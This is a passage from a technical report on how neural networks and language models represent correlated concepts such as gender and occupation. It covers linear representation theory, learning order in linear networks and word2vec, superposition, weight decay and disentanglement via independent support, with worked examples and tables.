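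Contexts that don't fully determine the next token are common in the model of Jiang and colleagues but may not be in practice. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that long contexts are almost always unique, so each appears in the training data with only one next token. When classes are balanced and each input has one correct label, networks trained until the loss is close to zero tend to separate all classes equally, which Papyan and colleagues (2020) called neural collapse.

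The team trained transformers on three artificial languages in which every context has one correct next token. In the simplest language, an input consists of a unique number, a word for a shade of red or blue, and a word for a variety of one of four shapes. The label names the combination, such as red circle, and nothing in the labels shows that a red circle has anything in common with a red square. Yet after 30 passes through the 800 examples, representations were more similar when they shared more attributes, as they would be if colour and shape each had their own direction. After 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened and the representations had moved towards being equally far apart, especially in larger models.

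This result limits the conclusion from Theorem 4, since longer training can destroy parallel differences when every context determines the concept's value. It may not apply directly to large language models. Zhao and colleagues note that language models are usually trained on fresh text rather than on the same examples thousands of times, and that short contexts at the start of a text recur with different continuations.

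### When differences stop short of parallel

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the course of training exactly for a simple linear network with two binary concepts. They measure how nearly parallel a concept's differences are by the cosine α between them. For the inputs, let ν_x be the variation due to the combination divided by the variation due to the concept itself, which is c²/a² in the geometric example. Let ν_y be the same ratio for the targets. At the end of training,

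α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

If both ratios are 1, the final cosine is zero, as with four equally separated clusters. If ν_y is 1 and ν_x is 0.01, the cosine is 0.82. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no variation due to the combination. Yang and colleagues present their formula as a more general account of the perfect alignment that Jiang and colleagues proved for a simplified setting.

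The cosine also depends on the initial weights. When they are very small, the cosine can come close to 1 and stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value. So even if the differences have stayed nearly parallel for a long time, further training may make them less parallel. In small image classifiers trained on Shapes3D, smaller initial weights gave a higher maximum cosine, and deeper networks gave a higher final cosine.

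The theory of Yang and colleagues seems to conflict with the experiments of Zhao and colleagues on the simplest language. Colour and shape enter its inputs as separate words, so under the theory ν_x should be near zero and the differences should remain parallel, but the transformers ended close to equal separation. A simplified model in the second paper may explain why. It adds up vectors for the input words and rescales each sum to unit length. This model ends in equal separation, but it keeps the structure of the concepts if the rescaling is removed. Transformers also normalize their representations repeatedly, whereas the linear network does not.

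The four combinations are equally common in Yang and colleagues' theory, and the classes are balanced in Zhao and colleagues' simplest language. Both therefore study inputs or labels that depend on combinations, and neither tests correlated concepts.

### From parallel to orthogonal directions

Parallel differences give each concept one direction but don't determine the angle between two concepts' directions. Theorem 7 of Jiang and colleagues addresses this for unrelated concepts, which they define as concepts that are separated in the dependency graph. The theorem assumes that the model's predictions are exact, and it applies to two tokens that differ only in the first concept. If a context leaves both concepts open, and is then changed to reveal the value of the second concept that the two tokens share, the change in the context's embedding is orthogonal to the difference between the tokens'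 vectors. Corollary 8 adds that if both concepts have matched representations, their directions are orthogonal.

Theorem 7 does not require the concepts to be separated. In the example, a female nurse is nine times as likely as a male nurse both when the context gives no information (0.45 against 0.05) and when the person is known to be a nurse (0.9 against 0.1). Learning the occupation cannot change the odds between two tokens that both have that occupation, however strong the correlation, so the change in the embedding must have a zero inner product with the nurses' gender difference.

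The conditions of Corollary 8 fail for correlated concepts. Matched representations require parallel differences, and exact predictions rule these out when the interaction term is nonzero. But if training makes the differences nearly parallel, the directions of the two concepts should also become nearly orthogonal.

Jiang and colleagues give a related explanation. The inner product of a concept's own embedding and unembedding differences has to be very large, so both vectors become long. The inner products between different concepts often have to stay small, and when two long vectors have a small inner product, the cosine between them is near zero.

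### Simulations with random dependencies

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory by drawing random directed graphs over three to seven binary concepts. They drew each concept's probability, given the values of its parents, uniformly from 0.3 to 0.7. They then sampled combinations of concept values, hid a random part of each and trained a model to predict the whole combination from the visible part. The model was a pair of lookup tables, one with a vector for each kind of context and the other with a vector for each token. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts.

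With all contexts and tokens included, differences for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.972 to 0.997 among unembeddings, 0.971 to 0.985 among embeddings, and 0.973 to 0.990 between the two sets. Differences for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, even when the concepts depended on each other. Training with Adam gave a similar pattern with somewhat lower cosines, between 0.91 and 0.996.

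The team then removed contexts and tokens:

| Training data | Concepts | Unembeddings | Embeddings | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 choices of which concepts to reveal | 10 | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| At most 100 choices of which concepts to reveal | 10 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| Some combinations and contexts missing | 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| Some combinations and contexts missing | 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

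With ten concepts, there are 1,024 possible subsets to reveal, so a small but varied selection of contexts was enough. Missing combinations did much more damage, mainly to the embeddings. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger models may not have trained long enough, or that the new zero probabilities disturb the alignment.

These simulations do not test strong correlations, because every conditional probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which limits the correlation between any two concepts to at most 0.4. At that limit, the interaction term is about 1.7, compared with 4.39 at a correlation of 0.8. The calculation with fixed embeddings gives an angle of 10 degrees at a correlation of 0.4 once p reaches 5. The cosine of that angle is 0.99, close to the simulated values. At a correlation of 0.98, the same p would leave an angle of 49 degrees.

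The number of dimensions may also have helped make the differences parallel. In the gender and occupation example, a model needs a third dimension, for the interaction, to reproduce all the correct probabilities. A model with one dimension per concept cannot fit both the zero probabilities and the interaction, and the zero probabilities affect the loss more. In further runs with fewer dimensions, the cosines were only slightly lower. Runs with more dimensions would better test whether gradient descent produces parallel differences when the model has enough dimensions to represent the interaction.

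### Evidence from language models

Jiang and colleagues also examined Llama 2, a language model from 2023, using the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had compiled. The differences between paired words were clearly aligned within a concept and almost orthogonal across concepts.

To test whether embeddings align with unembeddings, the team took sentences and their translations from books in four pairs of languages, such as French and Spanish. The average difference between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation aligned better with the unembedding representation of the matching language concept than with those of unrelated concepts. In a second test, on pairs of Winograd Schema sentences that differ in one or two words, the average cosine was 0.042 for matching contexts and tokens and 0.011 for the others.

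Jiang and colleagues regard this partial alignment as strong support for the theory. The ordering agrees with Theorem 5, but a cosine of 0.042 means an angle of about 88 degrees. Prediction also requires some alignment, whatever algorithm trained the model. The model has to assign more probability to French tokens in a French context and to Spanish tokens in a Spanish one, so the difference between the context embeddings must have a positive inner product with the difference between the token vectors. The Llama 2 results are therefore compatible with an effect of gradient descent, but they do not separate it from the alignment that prediction requires.

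Part of the gap between theory and real models may come from the networks' nonlinear functions. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide two-layer networks, two common types of nonlinearity cannot make positively aligned differences more parallel and generally make them less so. When they replaced the nonlinearity in the block just before Gemma 4 E2B's final representation with the identity function, the cosine rose for all 18 language-pair concepts, and the accuracy of linear classifiers on new conditions improved by about one percentage point on average.

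In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied the gradients of the next-token loss. At 19 points in the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, they used linear classifiers and regressions to find a subspace for each of 12 properties, such as part of speech. They measured how much of the gradient with respect to the representation lay in that subspace, compared with a random subspace of the same size, and then subtracted the result for a control task with random labels. The remainder, which they call Concept Energy, was positive in about 90% of measurements from step 64 onwards.

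Concept Energy usually first peaked before the property's decodability rose fastest, in 11 of 12 cases for the smaller model and 9 of 12 for the larger. When Wang and colleagues instead used the time at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, it preceded the fastest rise in only 4 of 12 cases for each model, so the order depends on how the event is defined. Almost half of the Concept Energy curves had more than one peak, and the later peaks often came after decodability had levelled off. The next-token loss thus remains sensitive to directions from which a concept is already decodable, much as the loss in Theorem 4 keeps lengthening differences that already separate the contexts.

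This supports the account of Jiang and colleagues only indirectly, if at all, because the experiments do not measure whether differences are parallel and do not compare correlated concepts. Wang and colleagues warn that a subspace found by a classifier can contain correlates of the property.

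## Why short training and few dimensions merge correlated concepts

With enough dimensions and unlimited training, a softmax model can represent gender and occupation in separate directions even when their correlation is 0.8, but separating them reduces the loss only slightly. Gradient descent tends to make such small improvements late, and they are the first to be lost when a network has too few dimensions.

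### The order in which a linear network learns

The clearest account of learning order concerns deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row with no nonlinear functions in between. Saxe and colleagues solved their training exactly in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). With two matrices, the network computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x,

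and gradient descent reduces the squared error between ŷ and the target y. The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the weights start very small, and that the learning rate is low enough to treat training as continuous.

The covariance between inputs and targets can be split into modes. Each mode consists of a pattern in the inputs, a matching pattern in the targets, and a number s for the strength of the link between them. Let a be the strength that the network has learned so far for one mode, and a₀ its starting value. With time measured in suitable units,

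da/dt = 2a(s − a)

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st)].

The factor a appears because the gradient for each matrix is multiplied by the other matrix. While both matrices are small, a barely changes. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), so strong modes are almost fully learned when weak ones have barely started to grow.

Training does not always follow this order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) lists the same conditions (squared error, orthogonal inputs, small initial weights) and gives a counterexample: a simplified next-token model trained with a weighted squared error learns all modes at the same time. Language models use cross-entropy instead, and the equation above is only a guide for that loss.

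### The shared part first, the difference later

To apply this to gender and occupation, code each concept as −1 or 1 and call the values z₁ and z₂. Each has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. As with height and foot length, their sum and difference are uncorrelated:

Var[(z₁ + z₂)/√2] = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

Var[(z₁ − z₂)/√2] = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

The shared mode separates female nurses from male engineers, and the difference mode separates female engineers from male nurses.

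Suppose that a linear network with two hidden units has to reproduce z₁ and z₂ from themselves. Its inputs are correlated, which breaks one of the assumptions, but inputs and targets vary along the same axes, so the modes still evolve separately. For a mode with variance λ,

da/dt = 2λa(1 − a).

The time to reach a given value of a is proportional to 1/λ, so the difference mode takes 1.8/0.2 = 9 times as long as the shared mode. At a correlation of 0.98, it takes 99 times as long.

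How much longer the difference takes to learn than the sum depends on the network's inputs. If each text had its own input, orthogonal to all others, and the network had to output z₁ and z₂, the strengths s would be the square roots of the variances, about 1.34 and 0.45. The network would then take only about three times as long to learn the difference as the sum.

The table shows how the delay affects the directions of the two concepts in the hidden layer in the case with the factor of nine, starting from a₀ = 0.001.

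| Time | Shared mode learned | Difference mode learned | Angle between the concept directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90° |
| 3 | 98% | 0.3% | 7° |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 26° |
| 17 | 100% | 47% | 69° |
| 25 | 100% | 96% | 89° |

At time 3, the network reproduces female nurses and male engineers almost perfectly, but its output for a male nurse is close to zero for both concepts. Gender and occupation lie on almost the same line at this point, and more training alone would separate them. If training stopped here, the network would still do well on a test made up mostly of common combinations.

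### The same order in word vectors

Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a similar order in a model much closer to language. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that inner products indicate which words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues replaced its loss with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors. With suitable settings, training then minimizes

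‖WWᵀ − M‖², where Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

The rows of W are the word vectors, Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency of words i and j occurring together. An entry of M is positive if its two words occur together more often than they would by chance. When the word vectors start small, the model learns the eigenvectors of M one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue, until it has used all its dimensions.

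Four words are enough for our example. Let each text describe one person, and draw pairs of words from it, where each word names the person's gender or occupation with equal probability. At a correlation of 0.8, "woman" and "nurse" then occur together 1.8 times as often as chance would produce, and "woman" and "engineer" 0.2 times as often. "Woman" occurs with itself twice as often as chance and never with "man". The matrix M has two positive eigenvalues:

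- 4.57, for "woman" and "nurse" against "man" and "engineer"
- 0.76, for "woman" and "engineer" against "man" and "nurse"

The second takes about six times as long to learn as the first. Until then, "woman" and "nurse" have practically the same vector, as do "man" and "engineer". (The negative eigenvalues play no part, because WWᵀ cannot have any.)

### One dimension for two concepts

A network with too few dimensions loses the same mode that a network with too little training has not yet learned. With a single hidden unit, the best linear code in the example keeps only the shared mode, which accounts for 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%. At a correlation of 0.98, it would account for 99%.

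The lost 10% comes entirely from errors on female engineers and male nurses, for whom z₁ and z₂ sum to zero. The code reproduces female nurses and male engineers exactly.

Correlation also determines which concepts merge when a network has fewer dimensions than concepts. If a third concept, such as the tense of the text, has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with gender and occupation, the three modes have variances of 1.8, 1 and 0.2. A linear network with two dimensions keeps the first two modes, so tense gets its own direction while gender and occupation share one. Without the correlation, all three variances would be 1, so they would not determine which concepts merge.

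With too few dimensions, some error is unavoidable, and the frequencies in the data determine where it occurs. The data distribution has no such influence at the softmax optimum when there are enough dimensions.

### When the best encoder stops being linear

Theorem 4.2 of Zhou and Klindt shows that the best encoder is "generically nonlinear" when the representation has m dimensions and the labels depend on n′ > m independent combinations of the latent concepts. The theorem keeps the assumptions of the result for sufficient dimensions and adds two more. The concepts must vary continuously over some region, with positive density throughout, and for each linear encoder under consideration, the region must contain points that the encoder maps to zero.

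The proof assumes that some linear encoder h(z) = Az is optimal and derives a contradiction:

1. If the encoder is optimal on average, it must be optimal at every z in the region. Otherwise a small local change to h would lower the loss. At every z, the average unembedding under the predicted probabilities must therefore equal the average under the correct ones.
2. Because m is smaller than n′, there are directions in which z can change while Az stays at zero. The predictions stay the same along them, so the average unembedding under the correct probabilities must stay the same too.
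3. The correct probabilities do change along these directions, in proportion to exponentials with different rates. Such exponentials are linearly independent, so the average can stay the same only if all unembeddings are equal.
4. A model with equal unembeddings gives every label the same probability. Some other linear encoder does better than that, so the first one was not optimal.

A small case makes the distortion visible. Let z₁ and z₂ be continuous, and let "she", "he", "ward" and "site" have logits z₁, −z₁, 2z₂ and −2z₂. The embedding is a single number h, and the unembeddings are 1, −1, 2 and −2. Solving the condition in step 1 gives the best h for each pair of values:

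| | z₂ = 0 | z₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| z₁ = 1 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Raising z₁ from 0 to 1 moves the embedding by 0.19 in one column and by 0.10 in the other. A linear encoder would move it by the same amount in both.

The theorem holds generically, but there are exceptions. If the logits are z₁, −z₁, z₂ and −z₂ and the unembeddings are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the best embedding is exactly (z₁ + z₂)/2. Step 3 fails here because the logits of "she" and "site" rise at the same rate in the direction that the encoder ignores. The theorem does not cover the original example, because its binary concepts give only four isolated points, which do not fill a region.

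Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with 8 latents and 64 labels, using representations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions. They compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear one that had three hidden layers, running each setting ten times. With 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, the nonlinear encoder always came closer to the correct probabilities. With 8 or 10, both encoders came close to zero divergence from those probabilities. The theory predicts this change at 8 dimensions, and the change appeared with exponential, Gaussian and spherical latents.

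However, the latents were not correlated in any of these distributions, so the sweep shows the effect of width alone. It doesn't show which concepts a narrow nonlinear encoder would merge. The variance calculation shows this for linear codes, but the theorem includes no comparable formula for nonlinear ones.

### Superposition and features that occur together

Interpretability researchers usually assume superposition, meaning that networks represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that most concepts are absent from most inputs. These researchers use "features" to mean concepts that are either present or absent, such as mentions of particular words.

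The simplest case in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has two features in one dimension. Suppose the network stores h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are never negative. When only one feature is present, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers f₁ from h and f₂ from −h. Shi and colleagues note that this decoder recovers almost all the variance as the features become sparser, whereas a linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained.

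Storing two features as f₁ − f₂ works perfectly if they never occur together, but if they usually do, the difference is usually close to zero and both are lost. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two reasons for sharing dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may share them only to save space, since they rarely appear in the same text. The days of the week may share them because the model needs the relations between them.

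Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) ran the first systematic experiments with correlated features in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of sparse features and reconstruct it with a ReLU. The two features in a correlated pair were always present or absent together, but their values were independent. The networks gave these features orthogonal directions when they had enough dimensions, and placed them side by side when they had fewer. They gave features that never occurred together opposite directions. In some conditions, a correlated pair merged into a single direction, as in the linear code above.

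These results showed that correlation affects the arrangement, but the pairs were artificial. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out that the difference between the two members of each pair still varied a lot, so merging them would have lost a lot of information. In real text, thousands of words vary together in far fewer patterns.

### How overlap can help

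Prieto and colleagues built their data from Wikipedia text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, without common function words, and recorded which of them occurred in each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. A network compressed each list f to m numbers and reconstructed it as

ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

Column wᵢ of W is the direction of word i. Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of that word is

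‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ, where the sum runs over all other words j.

Interference is the sum of what other words contribute to the reconstruction of word i. In the usual account of superposition, it is noise that the network keeps small by spreading the directions out and removes with the ReLU and a negative bias. But if words i and j usually occur together, a positive inner product between their directions adds to the reconstruction of word i when word i is present. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

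The one-dimensional code for gender and occupation has w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, so it reconstructs gender as ½z₁ + ½z₂, where z₁ is the person's gender and z₂ is their occupation. This reconstruction is correct for the nine people in ten for whom z₁ = z₂.

Words associated with the Beatles show the same effect. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list. In real text, it recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation examples that contained the word. When "Christmas" appeared alone, the network reconstructed it with a value of only 0.2, and words such as "December" brought the value closer to 1. When such words appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and the bias suppressed most of the false signal. As a result, the network reconstructed "Christmas" less well in unusual contexts.

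The available width determined how far the network used this scheme. Prieto and colleagues first trained small networks on 12 artificial features with correlations arranged in a circle, like those of the months:

| Dimensions | Arrangement of the 12 features |
|---|---|
| fewer than 6 | a circle, as in a linear network |
| 6 to 10 | pairs in opposite directions, separated by the ReLU |
| 12 | a direction at right angles for each feature |

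In the Wikipedia networks, words on similar subjects formed distinct clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. Some groups of words separated with fewer dimensions than others. The months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an ordered pattern. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard of accuracy, but 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

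The clusters do not prove that the network represents each word. Even words with less than 30% of their variance recovered fell into sensible clusters, because the network had placed them on directions shared by their whole subject area. Similarly, a direction for "nurse" close to those for other medical words could mean that the network represents little about nurses beyond the fact that the text is about medicine.

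Regular arrangements can also arise without correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using data with no correlations between the cities. The network arranged the cities as on a map because the task required their coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the team kept only the dimensions that encoded coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those dimensions.

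### Weight decay

Many networks train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain that this favours overlap because separate features need larger weights. Storing d features separately and filtering out the interference requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights sum to about d. For a code that keeps only m shared patterns, the sum is m. In the example, the sum is 2 for two separate directions and 1 for the merged code. In the Wikipedia networks with 800 dimensions, the clusters that had weakened became distinct again when the team added weight decay.

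The penalty can merge concepts even when the network has enough dimensions and unlimited time. For the linear network that reproduces z₁ and z₂, add μ times the sum of the squared entries of W to the loss, and let W both encode and decode. A mode of variance λ then contributes

λ(1 − a)² + μa,

which is smallest at a = 1 − μ/(2λ), or at zero if that is negative. With μ = 0.3, the network keeps 92% of the shared mode and 25% of the difference mode, and the two concept directions are 55 degrees apart. At μ = 0.4, the difference mode disappears and the directions merge, though the shared mode survives until μ reaches 3.6. Without weight decay, the two directions would be at right angles.

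Image classifiers show a similar loss of dimensions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional representations to distinguish ten kinds of image. With the weakest weight decay, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, compared with only 6 with the strongest. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one, so its width alone is a poor guide to whether correlated concepts have room for two directions.

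### Correlation makes training runs agree

The same paper, which first appeared in 2025, tested whether correlations make separate training runs arrive at the same arrangement. The networks received evidence for several classes and had to identify the class with the most evidence. A narrow linear layer forced the classes to share dimensions. In the main illustration, seven classes shared two dimensions.

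Stevinson and colleagues compared 45 pairs of runs under each of three conditions. With uncorrelated inputs, the angles between class directions varied widely from run to run. When classes were active in pairs, these angles were partly consistent across runs. When all classes were correlated in a circle, so that neighbours were often active together, the runs ended with almost the same arrangement, apart from rotation.

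As a result, attacks transferred between networks more often when there were correlations. Small input changes that caused errors in one network also caused errors in another in 5% of cases without correlations, 33% with paired classes and 98% with circular correlations. These percentages don't measure how similar the networks' arrangements are.

The paired classes ended up at right angles, whereas words that occur together overlapped in the Wikipedia networks, probably because the tasks differ. The presence of "December" helps a network reconstruct "Christmas". But a network that has to pick which of two active classes has more evidence needs the difference between them, and overlap would blur that difference. So a correlation can push two concepts together or apart, depending on whether their difference matters for the output.

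### Three outcomes that look alike

Limited training and limited width can lead a network to represent gender and occupation in three different ways. The rows below give the representation of each combination (G, O). The third uses the values from the example for Theorem 4.2.

| State | h(0,0) | h(1,0) | h(0,1) | h(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one shared direction | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
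| two directions at a small angle | (0, 0) | (1, 0.06) | (1, −0.06) | (2, 0) |
| nonlinear coding | (0, 0) | (0.19, 0) | (0.90, 0) | (1.00, 0) |

With one shared direction of this kind, no decoder, linear or otherwise, can tell female engineers from male nurses.

When their directions are 7 degrees apart, the concepts are separable by the definition used here, because the first entry gives G + O and the second, divided by 0.06, gives G − O. But the weights that read gender alone are about eight times as long as they would be for orthogonal directions, so they amplify noise in the representation about eight times as much. A network at time 3 in the training example is in this state.

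In the nonlinear case, all four combinations are distinct, but the effect of gender depends on occupation. The four points also lie on one line, as in the earlier example with four adjectives, so nonlinear coding and a shared direction can occur together. Under additional assumptions, sparse concepts may be recoverable from fewer dimensions than there are concepts.

Common measurements do not distinguish these states well. A classifier can be accurate on correlated data even after a complete merger, as the earlier example with G + O showed. A standard measure of how much of a dimension a feature has to itself, which Shi and colleagues call feature capacity, is

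‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², where the sum runs over all features, including i.

For two directions of equal length, this measure is 0.500 if they coincide, 0.504 if they are 7 degrees apart, and 1 if they are orthogonal. A more direct test uses all four combinations of the two concepts. If female engineers and male nurses have different representations, the concepts have not fully merged. The coding is additive if h(1,0) + h(0,1) − h(0,0) equals h(1,1), as it does in the first two rows. In the third row the sum is 1.09, while h(1,1) is 1.00.

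## Why rare combinations can matter more than the strength of the correlation

Female engineers and male nurses are rare, so they have little influence on a network that has trained only briefly or has few dimensions. Under other objectives, whether such people occur in the data at all matters much more than how often they occur.

### From independent concepts to independent support

Concepts have independent support if every combination of their values occurs, however rarely. Independent concepts always have independent support, but correlated ones can have it too, as gender and occupation do in the invented table. They don't have it in the limiting case, where all the engineers are male and all the nurses are female.

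*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) derives this condition from a causal definition of disentanglement, in which the entries of a disentangled representation stand for features that generate the data and do not cause one another. The features may still be correlated through a common cause. For example, an animal's genes affect both its fur colour and its number of legs. It is usually impossible to tell from observational data whether one feature causes another, so Wang and Jordan looked for a consequence of the definition that can be observed in the data. Their Theorem 9 shows that disentangled features must have independent support if the common cause can make a feature's values more or less probable but never rules any of them out.

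Checking for independent support can rule out some wrong representations. In Wang and Jordan's example, one feature lies between 1 and 2, another lies between 0 and 2, and a representation stores their sum and difference instead. If the sum is 4, both features must be 2, so the difference must be 0. If the sum is 1, the difference must be 1. The possible values of the difference depend on the sum, so the sum and difference do not have independent support.

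The same test rejects the sum and difference of gender and occupation, coded as −1 and 1, when all four combinations occur. A sum of 2 means a female nurse, so the difference must be 0, while a sum of 0 means the difference is 2 or −2. The test gives the wrong answer in the limiting case, where the rare combinations never occur. The difference is then always 0, so the sum and difference have independent support, while gender and occupation do not. The test also cannot distinguish height and foot length from their rotations in the Gaussian example, because Gaussian variables have no bounds and every rotated pair covers the whole plane.

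Independent support alone doesn't identify the concepts. In the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, the scrambled latents f(z) have the same distribution as the true latents z, and therefore the same support. Wang and Jordan's Theorem 11 excludes such cases with further assumptions about the map between two candidate representations. Roughly, these require that a map that mixes concepts anywhere also mixes them at the edges of the support, where the mixing is visible. Wang and Jordan credit other researchers with a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

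To measure violations, they rescale each entry to run from 0 to 1 and combine every value of each entry with every value of the others. Their score is the largest distance from any of these combinations to the nearest one that occurs. They tested it on four image collections, sampled so that the true concepts had correlations above 0.8. Each test compared the true concepts with a polynomial distortion of them. The score correctly identified the true concepts in 89% to 99.8% of these pairs. Total correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, did so in 86% of pairs on one collection and in 7% to 16% on the others. When the true concepts are correlated, a measure that rewards independence often gives a better score to a distorted version.

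Later theories combine conditions on which concept values can occur together with assumptions about how concepts affect the data. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define concepts by how they act on the observed variables, so their criteria don't change when the concepts become correlated. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that small changes in different concepts move the data in orthogonal directions. They claim that, under this assumption and some further technical conditions, dependent concepts can be identified without labels if all combinations of values can occur.

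Their example of a ball on a rectangular field shows why they need the support, which is the set of value combinations that can occur. Changing the ball's horizontal and vertical positions moves it in perpendicular directions, but so does changing its distance and angle from the centre. Horizontal and vertical position can take every combination of values, whereas distance and angle cannot, because the ball can be at the greatest distance only in the direction of a corner. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because that theorem allows almost any decoder.

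### A training penalty for missing combinations

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, arrived at independent support separately, by weakening the assumption of independent concepts. They turned it into a penalty that a network can minimize during training. For a batch of images with codes z, the penalty is

D = Σ max min ‖(a, b) − (zᵢ, zⱼ)‖.

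The sum is over all pairs of entries i and j. For each pair, the maximum is over every combination of a value a that entry i takes in the batch and a value b that entry j takes in the batch, and the minimum is over the images in the batch. The penalty is therefore large if some combination is far from the code of every image in the batch.

The full loss is

reconstruction error + γD,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the reconstruction error, the network could reduce D to zero by giving all images the same code. Roth and colleagues also added γD to existing methods such as the β-VAE, which has a factorized prior and a weight β on the term that pushes codes towards it.

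They check only pairs because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many concepts. Ten binary concepts have 1,024 combinations, but their 45 pairs have only four combinations each, or 180 in total.

The experiments used the same image collections and formula for correlating concepts as Träuble and colleagues. The table shows median scores on a standard measure of disentanglement, computed on uncorrelated test images. A score of 100 means each entry in the representation depends on only one concept. In the last column, one concept was correlated with all the others.

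| Images | Method | No correlation | One correlated pair | One concept correlated with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 38.0 |
| Shapes3D | support penalty alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 46.2 |
| Shapes3D | both | 91.2 | 80.9 | 63.5 |
| dSprites | β-VAE | 32.2 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| dSprites | support penalty alone | 34.9 | 13.6 | 15.1 |
| dSprites | both | 49.9 | 19.7 | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 25.6 | 20.5 | 11.8 |
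| MPI3D | support penalty alone | 32.8 | 28.4 | 16.1 |

On MPI3D the best value of β in the combined method was zero, which leaves only the support penalty. The penalty improved scores everywhere, by up to two thirds on Shapes3D when one concept was correlated with all the others. But it also improved scores on Shapes3D by 29% without correlation, so only part of the benefit comes from tolerating correlation. Strong correlations still lowered scores considerably, and scores on dSprites stayed low in absolute terms.

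How Roth and colleagues generated the correlations may explain some of this loss. Their formula gives every combination a nonzero probability, so the support is formally complete. But for a pair correlated as strongly as in the table, the lowest value of one concept and the highest value of the other are about e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely to occur together as a typical combination, so no batch will contain that combination. The true concepts then fill only a narrow diagonal band, which becomes nearly rectangular when rotated by 45 degrees. The penalty can therefore favour the sum and difference of the two concepts, as in the limiting case.

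### The bias that a mixed neuron needs

In these methods, independent support is something that researchers assume or reward. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that a similar condition can decide the outcome even when nothing in the objective mentions the support. They study a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes a list of concept values s and then reconstructs it:

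z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0.

The activities z cannot be negative, because neurons in the brain cannot fire at negative rates. Among all networks that reconstruct s perfectly, the theory looks for the one with the lowest energy,

average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²).

ReLUs and weight decay impose similar constraints on artificial networks. Dorrell and colleagues call a representation modular if each neuron depends on at most one concept, which makes it axis-aligned in this report's terms. Whittington and colleagues proved in 2023 that the optimal representation is modular when the concepts are independent. Dorrell and colleagues' newer theory covers any dataset.

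The intuition comes from comparing one neuron that mixes gender G and occupation O, each coded as −1 or 1, with two neurons that represent them separately. The separate neurons can compute G + 1 and O + 1, where the bias of 1 is just enough to keep their activity from going below zero. A mixed neuron that computes G − O needs no bias if the data include no male nurses, because its lowest value is then 0. But a single male nurse, for whom G − O is −2, is enough to require a bias of 2, which changes the neuron's activity for everyone.

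The average squared activities for the example, which do not come from the paper, are:

| Combinations that occur | Correlation | Two separate neurons | Neuron for G + O | Neuron for G − O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| all four | 0.8 | 4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
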